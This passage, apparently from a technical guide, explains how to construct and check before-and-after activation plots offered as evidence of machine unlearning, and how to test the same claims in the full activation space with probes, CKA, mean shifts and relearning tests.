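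For such questions, the study recommends the more direct approach of training a classifier on all the dimensions. A probe is this kind of classifier, trained on a model's activations.

### From cells to activations

The distortions that Chari and Pachter measured come from forcing many dimensions into two, so plots of activations should have them as well. The exact Jaccard distances and correlations depend on the data, so a plot of a language model's activations may keep a different share of neighbours than a plot of mouse neurons does.

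The favourable results for t-SNE and UMAP may carry over less well to a model's activations. Biologists usually define cell types by clustering, so the types are the groups that dominate the pattern of neighbours, and a method that preserves neighbourhoods will show them. Something similar may be true of image classes in the last layers of a classifier, because training pushes those classes apart. It need not be true of gender in a biography, which may affect only a few directions among hundreds. Accuracy above 90% for cell types therefore does not show that a plot would reveal gender if the activations encoded it.

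Biologists and unlearning researchers also use these plots for different purposes. A biologist often doesn't know how many kinds of cell a sample contains, and a plot can suggest where to look. A researcher studying unlearning already knows which class should be gone and wants to check whether it is. Lause and colleagues, the strongest defenders of the plots in this dispute, defend them as a source of hypotheses, which doesn't support using one as proof of forgetting.

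Gene counts are also noisier than activations. Sequencing captures only a sample of the RNA in each cell, so two identical cells give different counts, which makes distances in the full gene space less reliable. A model produces the same activations every time it is given the same input, apart from small rounding effects. Distances between activations can still mislead if a few very large coordinates dominate them, but there is less reason than in genomics to prefer the plot to the full space.

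Sequencing also destroys the cell, so a biologist can't measure the same cell before and after a treatment and has to compare two populations and judge how well they overlap. With two versions of a model, a researcher can run the same photograph through both and calculate how far its activation has moved.

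## Making a before-and-after plot and checking it

If both panels of a before-and-after figure show the same inputs, the change to the model could in principle explain any difference between them. In practice the difference may also come from the choice of layer, the scaling, the random seed or the way the two panels relate to each other. The following procedure limits these other causes, mostly by settling the choices before anyone sees how the colours fall:

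1. Fix the inputs, including some that neither version of the model has trained on.
2. Choose the layer and the token position.
3. Scale both versions' activations in the same way.
4. Decide whether to project the two versions separately, together, or onto a map made from the original alone.
5. Fix the projection's settings and starting layout.
6. Repeat the projection with other seeds and other inputs.
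7. Measure how much the plot distorts the activations.
8. Report all the runs, including those that look worse.

### Inputs, layer and scale

An edit trained on 500 photographs of frogs may change the model's activations on those photographs but not on other photographs of frogs, so the plot should include both training and held-out photographs, in different colours. Both panels also need the same number of points, since that number affects the gaps between clusters in UMAP.

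The plan should include the token position because a change may be easy to see at one position and hard to see at another. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 language models, each fine-tuned on a narrow topic such as false facts about baking, with the models they came from. For each pair, it averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. A plot of the last token of each text would use different vectors and might show a smaller or larger change.

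Scaling each model's activations separately can hide a change. Suppose one number in the activation reflects gender, and its standard deviation across inputs is 4 before an edit and 0.4 afterwards. If the researcher rescales every number in each model to a standard deviation of 1, this number will look equally important in both panels. Dividing both models' activations by the original model's standard deviations keeps the change visible, because this number then has a standard deviation of 1 before the edit and 0.1 afterwards.

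### Separate, joint and fixed maps

There are three common ways to relate the panels. Separate maps come from running the projection once for each model. A joint map comes from running it once on both models' activations together, so each input has two points. A fixed map uses coordinates computed from the original model's activations alone, and the edited model's activations are then placed in them.

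A small example shows how much this choice matters. Four photographs have activations with only three numbers each, and two different edits change them:

| Photograph | Original | After edit A | After edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 10) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Frog 2 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 10) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Ship 1 | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 10) | (2, 0, 4) |
| Ship 2 | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 10) | (2, 2, 4) |

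Edit A adds 10 to the third number of every activation. Edit B moves the difference between frogs and ships from the first number to the third. Neither edit changes the distance between any two photographs within a model, so frogs and ships remain as easy to tell apart as before. The PCA plots nevertheless look like this:

| Type of map | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Same picture as before | Same picture as before |
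| Joint | Two islands, one for each model | Frogs and ships apart in both models |
| Joint, after subtracting each model's average | Edited points on top of the originals | Frogs and ships apart in both models |
| Fixed, from the original model | Edited points on top of the originals | Each frog on top of a ship |

The joint map splits after edit A because the variance along the third number is 25, compared with 4 along the first and 1 along the second. PCA therefore uses its first axis for the constant offset that the edit added. A reader who saw the two clusters might conclude that the edit had transformed the representation.

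The fixed map's error matters more for forgetting. The original activations don't vary along the third number, so the map leaves it out. When edit B moves the class difference to that number, the two classes merge in the plot although they are still 4 apart. In a figure for concept erasure, the edit would wrongly appear to have worked. Chari and Pachter showed with random points that a fixed t-SNE or UMAP map can also make formless data look structured.

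### How an offset affects a joint map

Offsets occur in real models. The study of narrow fine-tuning found that this kind of fine-tuning often adds a constant shift to the activations, even for unrelated text. A similar offset appears in models that represent pictures and captions in a shared space. *Fill the Gap* (2025) plots 2,500 photographs with their captions, and both PCA and UMAP place the photographs in one region and the captions in another.

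In *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), training moved the average picture and caption vectors only slightly apart, but a linear classifier could then distinguish pictures from captions perfectly. Two sets separated like this may still have much the same internal arrangement. *TextME* (2026) subtracts each set's average from its vectors, after which a network trained only on text vectors also works on vectors for other kinds of data.

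Whether a joint map splits depends on the projection as well as the offset. Suppose 1,000 inputs have activations in 1,000 dimensions, with an independent standard deviation of 1 in each, so that two inputs are typically about 45 apart. An edit adds the same vector to all of them:

- If the vector has length 10, the variance along its direction is 26, against 1 in every other direction, and PCA shows two islands. But t-SNE gives about 64% of each point's neighbour probability to the same input in the other model, which is only 10 away (at a perplexity of 30, treating the other inputs within each model as equally distant). It will probably draw the two models on top of each other.
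- If the vector has length 60, every other input in the same model is closer than the input's own copy in the other. t-SNE and UMAP then have almost nothing to hold the models together, and they will show two islands as well.

Subtracting each model's average before a joint projection removes the offset, which may be an important part of the change. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*, studied 31 language models that other groups had fine-tuned to answer questions by choosing a label. At every matrix changed by fine-tuning, they replaced the effect of the change with its average over a set of prompts. Of the 22 models that fine-tuning had improved by 8 to 25 percentage points, 20 still gained between 4.5 and 10.7 points with these constants alone. When they instead removed the constants and kept the rest, the models retained a median of 94% of their gain. An offset can thus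 change behaviour considerably, even if the model has other ways to produce the same result. A caption for a centred joint map should give the length of the offset and compare it with the typical distance between inputs.

### What separate maps allow readers to compare

Mapping the before and after activations separately avoids the offset problem, but positions and gaps in one map then have no fixed relation to those in the other. This is partly because t-SNE and UMAP layouts depend on the points' initial positions.

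In *LambdaLens*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a layout depends on its starting coordinates. They used a version of t-SNE for networks, such as papers linked by citations, and compared layouts of the same network. For each pair, they centred both layouts and rotated or flipped one to fit the other as closely as possible (Procrustes alignment). They then divided the root-mean-square distance between matching points by the root-mean-square distance of the reference layout's points from its centre. Random starts alone produced differences of roughly 17% to 27%. To study the effect of one setting, they therefore gave all runs the same starting coordinates, seed and other settings.

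A before-and-after comparison can use the same approach, but a shared start can make the two panels look more alike than the activations are, because groups that share no neighbours tend to stay where they started. Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) point out in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* that aligning the plots afterwards can't undo a rearrangement that isn't a rotation or a reflection, such as two of five islands swapping places.

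Some programs align the maps while making them. *How to use AlignedUMAP*, in the documentation for the standard UMAP program, umap-learn, describes computing both maps at once, with a constraint on how far a shared point may differ between them. *2-MAP* (Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds a similar term to UMAP's loss and chooses its weight automatically, to encourage alignment with little harm to either map. These maps are easier to compare by eye, but the constraint reduces the movement that a before-and-after figure is meant to show, so a small movement may only mean that the constraint was strong.

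Another option is to compare classes instead of points. *A General Framework for Comparing Embedding Visualizations Across Class-Label Hierarchies* (Manz, Lekschas and colleagues, 2024) scores how much each class overlaps with others in a plot, which classes surround it and how large it is relative to them. The paper includes two plots that look almost identical even though measures based on individual points differ greatly between them. For separate t-SNE or UMAP maps, overlap is the most useful of the three scores, because the arrangement of well-separated clusters is largely arbitrary.

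A before-and-after comparison needs more than one type of map. Separate maps show whether the classes still form groups in each model, and a joint PCA plot, after centring, shows whether individual inputs moved relative to the rest. If the two disagree, the conclusion depends on the choice of map.

### Comparison plots

Two panels can't show how much difference to expect if the edit had done nothing, or if it had worked perfectly. Four further plots help with this:

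| Extra plot | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The original model with another projection seed | How much the projection varies by itself |
| A second model, trained on all the data from a different random start | How much models differ when neither has forgotten anything |
| A retrained model | What the forget set looks like to a model that never saw it |
| The edited model with shuffled labels | What complete mixing looks like with groups of these sizes |

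If the original model's two plots differ as much as the "before" and "after" panels do, the figure gives no evidence of a change. Comparing the original with the second, retrained model is a stricter test, because two training runs differ more than two runs of a projection. Several retrained models would be better still, since a single one doesn't show how much they vary.

Each independently trained model needs its own map. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) plots several image-text models with PCA and finds that absolute positions differ arbitrarily between models, although the angles between images and texts stay much the same. A joint or fixed map of a retrained model and an edited one would mostly show this arbitrary difference in coordinates.

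Concept erasure has no retrained model to compare against, so the plot with shuffled labels matters more. If 50 of 2,000 points are red, even random colours will produce a few red clumps, and readers need to see how many before they judge the panel with the real labels.

When a language model is too expensive to retrain, a researcher can apply the same editing method to an unrelated forget set of the same size. If the original forget set's points move just as much, the movement comes from editing in general, not from forgetting.

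### Why repeating the plot is not enough

Rerunning the projection with another seed tests only the randomness inside the program. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* reports that, on an artificial dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from one UMAP run to the next. Aligning many runs and plotting each point at its median position recovered the clusters in the data. But in a test on data without clusters, taking the median did not remove the false patches, because they appeared in every run.

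The remedy is to vary the data before each run by adding noise or leaving out some of the points. The 1% or 5% noise that reduced the false patches had little effect on the plots' average quality, but larger amounts made the plots worse at keeping neighbours together. With a model, a better option is to run a new batch of inputs, which biologists can rarely do, because accidental clumps in one batch of photographs are unlikely to recur in the next.

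Hasan and colleagues tested three kinds of variation on five datasets: drawing a new sample from the existing points, duplicating some of the outliers, and adding noise. They scored each plot on trustworthiness, which is high if neighbours in the plot are also neighbours in the data, and continuity, which is high if neighbours in the data stay neighbours in the plot. t-SNE generally scored higher than UMAP on both, but a good score didn't guarantee a stable plot. In a plot of blood cells, one cell type scattered and mixed further with another after they duplicated outliers equal to 2% of the data.

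PCA was also sensitive to outliers. In data from roundworm cells, a PCA plot showed several paths along which neurons develop. After the researchers duplicated outliers equal to 1% of the data, only one path remained clearly visible. A forget set can contain unusual inputs, so adding or removing a few of them could change a PCA plot of activations in the same way.

The study gives no general threshold for how much change is too much, because that depends on the question. The checks are practical to run, since a full set of runs with one kind of variation took about 43 minutes on a laptop for 6,188 cells.

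A pattern that recurs with new inputs may still be misleading. If a PCA plot leaves out the direction that carries gender, the colours for each gender will mix in every sample, so a stable pattern is weak evidence that the gender information has gone.

### Checking what the plot distorts

The simplest check is to draw a line from each point to its nearest neighbour in the full space. *LayerFlow* (2025), a tool for exploring language models, draws these lines on a PCA plot of BERT's vectors for words related to "strike". Many of the lines run between two clusters that look separate in the plot, so the gap is misleading.

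When an expected class is missing from a t-SNE or UMAP plot, it helps to know which stage lost it. Both methods first build a graph of neighbours and then draw it. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, score the graph before any drawing takes place. For each point, they compute

precision = weight of links to points with the same label / weight of all links.

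Their second score, recall, measures whether the class holds together. In its most lenient form, it is

recall = same-label points linked to this one / (those points + same-label points it can't reach),

where a point can reach another if a chain of links connects them through their own class. Recall is 1 if the whole class forms one connected piece.

They tested the scores on three well-separated groups of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision was 1 but recall was very low, and t-SNE broke each group into many small clusters. At a perplexity of 5, both scores were 1. At 149, precision fell to 0.37 because most of the link weight went to other groups.

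The scores can also reveal errors in the plot. In UMAP plots of 19,029 nerve fibres from the brain, one class appeared to be split in two by another, but the split class had very high recall, so the graph had kept it together. When UMAP was run again with the same settings, the class appeared in one piece.

Suppose that after unlearning, frogs make up a tenth of the points and look scattered in the second panel. If their precision is 0.9, the graph still groups them, and the scatter comes from the drawing. If it is 0.1, about the level expected by chance, the neighbourhoods themselves are mixed, though a probe may still be able to identify the frogs.

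Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, check each point separately:

1. List a cell's distances in the plot to the nearest half of the other cells, in order.
2. Find the nearest half in the data before projection and list the plotted distances to those cells, in their order in the data.
3. Compute the correlation between the two lists, which is the cell's reliability score.
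4. Shuffle each gene's values among the cells, repeat the projection and compute the scores again, to find out what scores look like when neighbours are random.

A cell's position counts as dubious if its score is no better than the lowest 5% of the shuffled scores. In a published t-SNE plot of 24,985 cells from *Hydra*, a freshwater animal, 4.77% of the positions were dubious. One type of neuron appeared as two clusters with nearly indistinguishable gene activity, and one of these clusters was made up of dubious points. Raising the perplexity from 40 to 230 reduced the dubious share to 0.51% and joined the two clusters.

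Their method usually treats PCA output as the data before projection, so it can't detect anything PCA has already lost. A researcher who uses it to choose a perplexity should choose once, on the original model, and keep that value for the edited one. Otherwise the two panels will differ in settings as well as in the model.

*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) presents a program that draws an ellipse at each point to show how much the plot stretches distances there, and in which direction. In a test on two groups with standard deviations of 10 and 1, UMAP drew the groups at similar sizes, but the ellipses were smaller in the more spread-out group. This correctly indicated that a centimetre of the plot represented a greater distance there.

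The program also flags points whose true neighbours are scattered across the plot. Sankaran and colleagues ran it on 2,000 of the *Hydra* cells and found such points at both perplexities they tried. At a perplexity of 80, the flagged points lay in the gaps between cell types, which suggests that the gaps were exaggerated. At 500, the main types blended more gradually, but some neighbours ended up on opposite edges of the plot. No single setting was right for every part of the data.

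They also ran UMAP on blood cells from a random start. One cell type split into groups on opposite sides of the plot, even though these groups shared many neighbours. The coordinates alone would not have revealed the error. But the flags depend on thresholds the user chooses, so a paper should report them and apply the same ones to both panels.

### Drawing and reporting the figure

Points that cover each other can make mixed groups look pure. If 500 red points lie among 500 blue ones and the program draws red last, the group may look entirely red. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* recommends making points smaller and more transparent, drawing them in random order, or drawing larger groups first so they don't hide the smaller ones. For PCA, it also suggests plotting later components. In its plot of human genetic data, one group overlapped with others on the first two components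 but separated from them on the third.

Besides labels, colour can show information from the full space. *Embedding Comparator* (2019) colours words by how much fine-tuning changed their neighbours. After fine-tuning on sentiment, for example, the nearest neighbours of "bore" changed from words like "carrying" to words like "dull". In an unlearning figure, such colours would show whether the forgotten class changed more than the rest, even if the layout is unreliable.

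Interactive tools make it easier to find changes, including the ones a researcher hopes to find. One researcher used *Emblaze* (2022), which animates the transition between plots, to compare BERT with a version fine-tuned on a database of facts. The researcher selected a cluster of phrases containing the word "friend", watched it break up and took this as confirming an existing belief that the original model relied too much on wording. One hand-picked cluster is weak support for that belief. A paper that reports such an example should include the number of clusters the researcher looked at.

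The methods section should give the software version, all settings, the starting layout, the number of inputs, and the share of variance or neighbours that the plot preserves. It should also describe the alternatives the researcher tried. Plots from other seeds and settings can go in an appendix.

### Signs of a weak figure

- **One seed.** The arrangement may be an accident of the start, particularly if the caption doesn't say what the start was.
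- **One setting.** The paper gives no sign that another perplexity or n_neighbors would lead to the same conclusion, or that the researcher chose the value before seeing the result.
- **No reference model.** Readers can see that something changed, but not whether a retrained model would look the same or whether an ordinary training run would differ as much.
- **Points drawn over one another.** The visible colour depends on the drawing order, and a small forget set may be underneath.
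- **Unmatched panels.** The two panels use different inputs, numbers of points or scaling, or the caption doesn't say whether the maps are separate, joint or fixed.

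## Measuring the change in the full activation space

A before-and-after plot suggests a claim about a model's activations, and researchers can test that claim on the activations themselves, which no projection has distorted. The right test depends on the claim:

| Claim | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The groups mix | kNN accuracy, silhouette score | A difference along one direction among many |
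| Nobody can recover the label | Linear and nonlinear probes | Whatever a better probe would find |
| The model matches a retrained one | CKA, mean shift | Directions with little variance |
| The model no longer uses X | Interventions on activations | Copies of X elsewhere in the model |
| The model can't quickly relearn X | Relearning test | Recovery with more data or training |

### Whether the groups mix

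kNN accuracy is a direct test of whether groups mix. For each activation, the researcher finds the k nearest others in the full space, predicts the most common label among them and counts how often the prediction is right. The search should skip tokens from the same text and near-copies of the same photograph, because these would usually share a label anyway.

If the forget set is small, accuracy can be misleading. Suppose frogs make up 1% of the inputs, but 20% of a typical frog's neighbours are frogs. If another class is more common than frogs among every frog's neighbours, the accuracy on frogs is zero, even though frogs are 20 times as common near other frogs as they would be by chance. Papers should also report the share of neighbours with the same label.

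The silhouette score, computed from distances in the full space, measures how far apart the groups are relative to their spread. The score can be near zero even when the activations still encode the label. In the earlier example of two classes in 1,000 dimensions, points are about 44.7 apart within a class and 44.9 apart between classes, so the score is about 0.004. A linear classifier still gets 97.7% of the points right, because it can give zero weight to the 999 directions that carry no information about class.

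### Whether a probe can recover the label

A linear probe is the usual test for this. To run one:

1. Split the inputs into training, validation and test sets, keeping all the tokens of a text in the same set.
2. Train the probe on the edited model's activations, and use the validation set to choose its settings.
3. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
4. Compare this with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.
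5. Repeat the procedure with random labels.

Testing the edited model requires training a new probe on its activations. In the previous section's example with four photographs, edit B moved the difference between frogs and ships from the first number in the activation to the third. A probe trained on the original model would still rely on the first number and do no better than guessing, but one trained on the edited model would make no mistakes.

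Training a probe on random labels can reveal errors in the procedure. If the labels have no connection to the inputs, the probe's accuracy on the test set should be no better than guessing, and a higher score suggests that the test set overlaps with the training set. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a check that shuffled labels among whole sequences. On a bracket-matching task with a 24.2% baseline, probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged between 24.2% and 24.3% accuracy, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

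Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise. They give each word one random label, the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well on new text by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on these control labels. A probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 92% on the control labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so much of its accuracy may come from memorisation. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and nonlinear ones low.

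A before-and-after comparison should give accuracy on the real labels and on the control labels, as well as the difference between them (selectivity). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes ran on a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. An edit could therefore change selectivity just by making words harder to tell apart.

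Shuffling labels within groups tests whether a probe relies on a confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish successful from failed states at various positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. It therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other. Similarly, shuffling gender labels among people with the same occupation would show how much of a gender probe's accuracy comes from occupation.

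### What a failed probe leaves open

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, with these settings and this much data, did not predict the label from the activations. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, treat such a failure as evidence about the stated protocol, not as proof that the activations and the label are independent. Even the failure of every possible linear classifier, a stronger result, would not establish independence.

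Suppose the activations for frogs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for ships are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so logistic regression, a common linear probe, learns nothing from them. A small neural network can classify all four points correctly by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign.

Using several nonlinear probes is better than relying on one, because they fail for different reasons. A nearest-neighbour classifier does poorly if most of the variance is unrelated to the label. A kernel machine classifies a point by its similarity to training examples, so its performance depends on how quickly that similarity falls with distance. A neural network may overfit if it has little data. A more flexible probe also isn't always a stronger test. In one experiment in *Refit the Probe*, a network with one hidden layer reached 52.5%, while a linear probe reached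 56.0%.

One can also measure the dependence between activations and labels without training a classifier. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures whether pairs of inputs with similar activations also tend to have similar labels. With suitable similarity functions, its true value is zero only if activations and labels are independent, but an estimate from a finite sample can still miss a weak dependence.

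Some researchers remove the direction that a probe found, train a new probe, and repeat until the probe fails. They interpret the number of directions removed as the number the model uses for the concept. Jin and colleagues prove that this count can depend on the coordinates. Suppose a label is the sign of a number S, and an activation is the pair (S + N, N), where N is unrelated noise with the same normal distribution as S. A probe can recover S exactly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Removing that direction leaves only the sum of the coordinates, S + 2N, which still predicts the label 65% of the time. The procedure therefore removes two directions, although the label depends only on S. It would remove only one if the activation were (S, N).

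### Whether two models represent inputs alike

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA as a way to compare networks whose coordinates don't match. It measures whether pairs of inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. To compute it, the researcher runs the same inputs through both models and puts the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's average,

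CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in M. This is linear CKA, the most common version. If each activation is a single number, it equals the squared correlation between the two models.

Skipping the centring step can make uncorrelated activations look similar. Suppose one model gives four photographs the values 9, 9, 11 and 11, and another gives them 9, 11, 9 and 11. The two sets of values are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. Without centring, the formula gives 0.98, because all the values are close to 10. The formula printed in *Erased, but Not Gone* doesn't include centring, so anyone who copies it has to centre the tables first.

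Rotating a model's activations, reordering their coordinates or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them in one direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose a score that stretching affects because they had proved that a score unaffected by every reversible linear change can't distinguish between models with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

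CKA can be close to 1 after an edit has removed a label completely, and low when the label is intact. Two edits to the example in 1,000 dimensions show this, assuming a very large number of inputs:

| Edit | Best linear classifier | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction that separates the classes | 97.7% falls to 50% | 0.99 |
| Add two unrelated directions with a variance of 100 | Stays at 97.7% | 0.22 |

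CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance, whether or not they matter for the label. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations, which is the effect in the second row. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), duplicated features and unequal scaling also affect CKA.

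Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, tested CKA on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They took the network's activations for 10,000 images and moved those for one class away from the rest, in a direction that kept the classes linearly separable. CKA between the original and altered activations fell towards 0, although one linear classifier could still label more than 90% of both sets correctly. Moving the activations for a single image far enough had a similar effect. They also trained a network so that a chart of CKA between its layers looked like a Christmas tree, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%.

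Too few inputs inflate the CKA score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated activations have a positive CKA, which grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For independent, normally distributed activations with equal variance in d dimensions, the expected score for n inputs is about d/(n + d), or 0.80 with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. Real activations usually vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA became stable at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

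Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline by shuffling the rows of one table, so that each input's activation in one model is paired with a random input's activation in the other. They recompute CKA for each shuffle and set a threshold, t, that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is (CKA − t)/(1 − t), or zero if CKA is below t. For example, a raw CKA of 0.85 and a t of 0.80 give a calibrated score of 0.25. If a paper reports the highest CKA among many pairs of layers, the baseline has to use the highest CKA among the same pairs in each shuffle.

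They also measured what fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours two models have in common. For unrelated models, the expected fraction among n inputs is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of dimensions. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%. This makes the overlap a useful second measure of similarity, but it depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far away they are.

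Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimate of CKA can be free of bias on average. They study a related distance that does have an unbiased estimate:

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩,

where K and L describe the similarities between inputs in the two models, after centring, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the average product of matching entries. CKD also registers a change in overall scale, which CKA ignores. Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating its uncertainty by resampling, except when the distance is close to zero, where resampling becomes unreliable.

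### The direction and size of the mean shift

Because of the centring, CKA doesn't change if an edit adds the same vector to every activation. Comparing averages detects this. For a set of inputs, the mean shift is

Δ = average activation after the change − average activation before it.

*Erased, but Not Gone* measures how the average activation shifts from the original model to the edited one, and from the original to a retrained one, separately for the forget set and the retain set. It compares the directions of the two shifts by the cosine of the angle between them, and their sizes by dividing the edited model's by the retrained model's. If retraining moves the average by (3, 4) and an edit moves it by (6, 8), the cosine is 1 and the ratio is 2, so the edit moved the average in the right direction but twice as far. An edit that moved it by (−4, 3) would have a ratio of 1 but a cosine of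 0.

The mean shift can be small even when individual activations move a lot. If half the frog activations moved one way and the other half moved the same distance in the opposite direction, the mean shift would be zero.

Comparing directions also requires the models to have matching coordinates, which independently trained models generally don't. The CIFAR-10 networks in that study started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, so their coordinates probably match at least partly. If the models started from unrelated weights, the researcher would first have to use retained inputs to rotate one model's activations to fit the other's.

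### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can predict a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In amnesic probing, they remove the directions that predict the property and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Without this control, they might mistake the damage caused by removing any directions for evidence that the property matters.

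If removing a direction from the activations doesn't change the output, the model may still have the information in other directions. *Refit the Probe* recommends training a new probe after the removal. If the new probe can still predict the property, the intervention didn't test what happens without that property.

Wang and Lu avoid removing directions by replacing activations with those from a matching image without the visual cue. This keeps the replaced values within the range the model normally produces. They measure the effect on the score for the class that the model originally predicted:

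(original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue in the image).

If removing the cue from the image lowers the score from 8 to 3, and replacing the activations lowers it from 8 to 4, the result is 4/5, so the replacement has reversed 80% of the cue's effect. Wang and Lu exclude images where removing the cue makes little difference, because the denominator would be close to zero.

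A low value at one layer shows only that replacing those particular activations doesn't undo the effect.

### How quickly the ability returns

The relearning test compares how much training an edited model and a retrained one need to recover an ability. Both train on the same few forgotten examples with the same settings, and the researcher counts the steps each takes to reach a chosen accuracy on other examples of the same kind. For a language model, the test questions should concern facts that the relearning data neither state nor imply, because otherwise the model may be learning the answers from that data rather than recovering them.

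*Erased, but Not Gone* trained the models on five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes through those images they needed to recognise 90% of that class's test images. Seven of ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes. An edited model that needed far fewer would probably have kept something from its original training.

The results must also include accuracy on the other classes, because a model can reach 90% on the forgotten class by giving almost every image that label. One edited model recovered in four or five passes, but it then classified none of the retained test images correctly. Slow relearning is limited evidence of forgetting, since more examples or a different learning rate might have restored the ability sooner.

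### Why each score needs a reference spread

One retrained model can't show how much scores vary between training runs. *Erased, but Not Gone* trained ten models without the forgotten class and compared every pair. The reference interval for CKA was 0.78 to 0.84 on the forget set and 0.91 to 0.94 on the retain set. For the cosine between mean shifts on the retain set, it was 0.44 to 0.65. A cosine of 0.5 on the retain set is therefore normal for a retrained model, even though it might look like a failure to match retraining.

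They also tested another retrained model that they hadn't used to compute these intervals. They didn't find it inconsistent with retraining on any of their six measures, though the result on one was inconclusive. They treat a score outside the interval as evidence against a match, but they don't take a score inside it as proof that the model has forgotten.

Ten retrained models give only a rough idea of how much scores vary. Even if an edited model were no different from them, a score such as its probe accuracy would be the highest or lowest of the eleven 18% of the time (2 in 11). Lowering that chance to 5% would take 39 retrained models. Training that many is affordable for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

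Suppose a probe correctly labels 46% of 1,000 test photographs from a forgotten class, one of ten. The standard error from the choice of photographs is about 1.6 percentage points. What the result means depends on the reference:

| Reference | What 46% shows |
|---|---|
| 10%, from guessing among ten classes | The class is still partly recoverable, so erasure has failed |
| Ten retrained models between 41% and 49% | The edited model is within the range for unlearning on this test |
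| Ten retrained models between 75% and 80% | The edit has made the class harder to recover than retraining does |

The last row is realistic, since probes on retrained CIFAR-10 models reached 77.4% in Gao and colleagues' study and 45.1% in *Erased, but Not Gone*. The two studies trained their models and probes separately, so a figure from one can't serve as a reference for the other. Researchers have to run the same probe, with the same data and settings, on the edited model and every retrained one.

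The 10% baseline also assumes that the probe uses all ten labels equally often. A probe that labelled every photograph a frog would score 100% on frogs, even if the activations contained no information. The paper should therefore report how often the probe gives the forgotten label to photographs of other classes.

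## Judging a plot offered as evidence of unlearning

A model retrained without a class may still group images of that class, and most captions don't mention this. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, a linear probe recovered the forgotten class 45.1% of the time after retraining, compared with 98.2% for the original network. A visible cluster therefore doesn't prove that unlearning failed. Damage to the whole network also scatters points, so scattered points don't prove that unlearning worked.

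A network can group images from a class it was never trained on because the features it learned for other classes apply to them too. If it has learned to tell ships from birds, it probably responds to smooth metal, wings and open sky. Photographs of airplanes combine all three, so the network computes similar activations for them even without a label for airplanes.

How well a probe can identify a class after a model is retrained without it depends on the class. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* describes removing each CIFAR-10 class in turn, retraining, and training a probe to tell the removed class from the rest. The probe was right 71.4% of the time for cats and 87.4% for trucks, so a model retrained without one class is a poor reference for unlearning another.

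### Seven methods compared with retraining

The main experiments in *Erased, but Not Gone* use ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with ten retrained models as the reference and another held out as a check. Training the ten took just under an hour on one A100 graphics processor, so for networks of this size, cost is no reason to leave a retrained model out of a figure. The study tests seven unlearning methods:

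- SCRUB trains the network to agree with the original model on retained images and to disagree with it on forgotten ones.
- Boundary Shrink trains it to give each forgotten image the label of the nearest other class.
- UNSIR trains it on artificial noise that carries the forgotten label, then repairs it with retained images.
- Amnesiac gives the forgotten images wrong labels and continues training.
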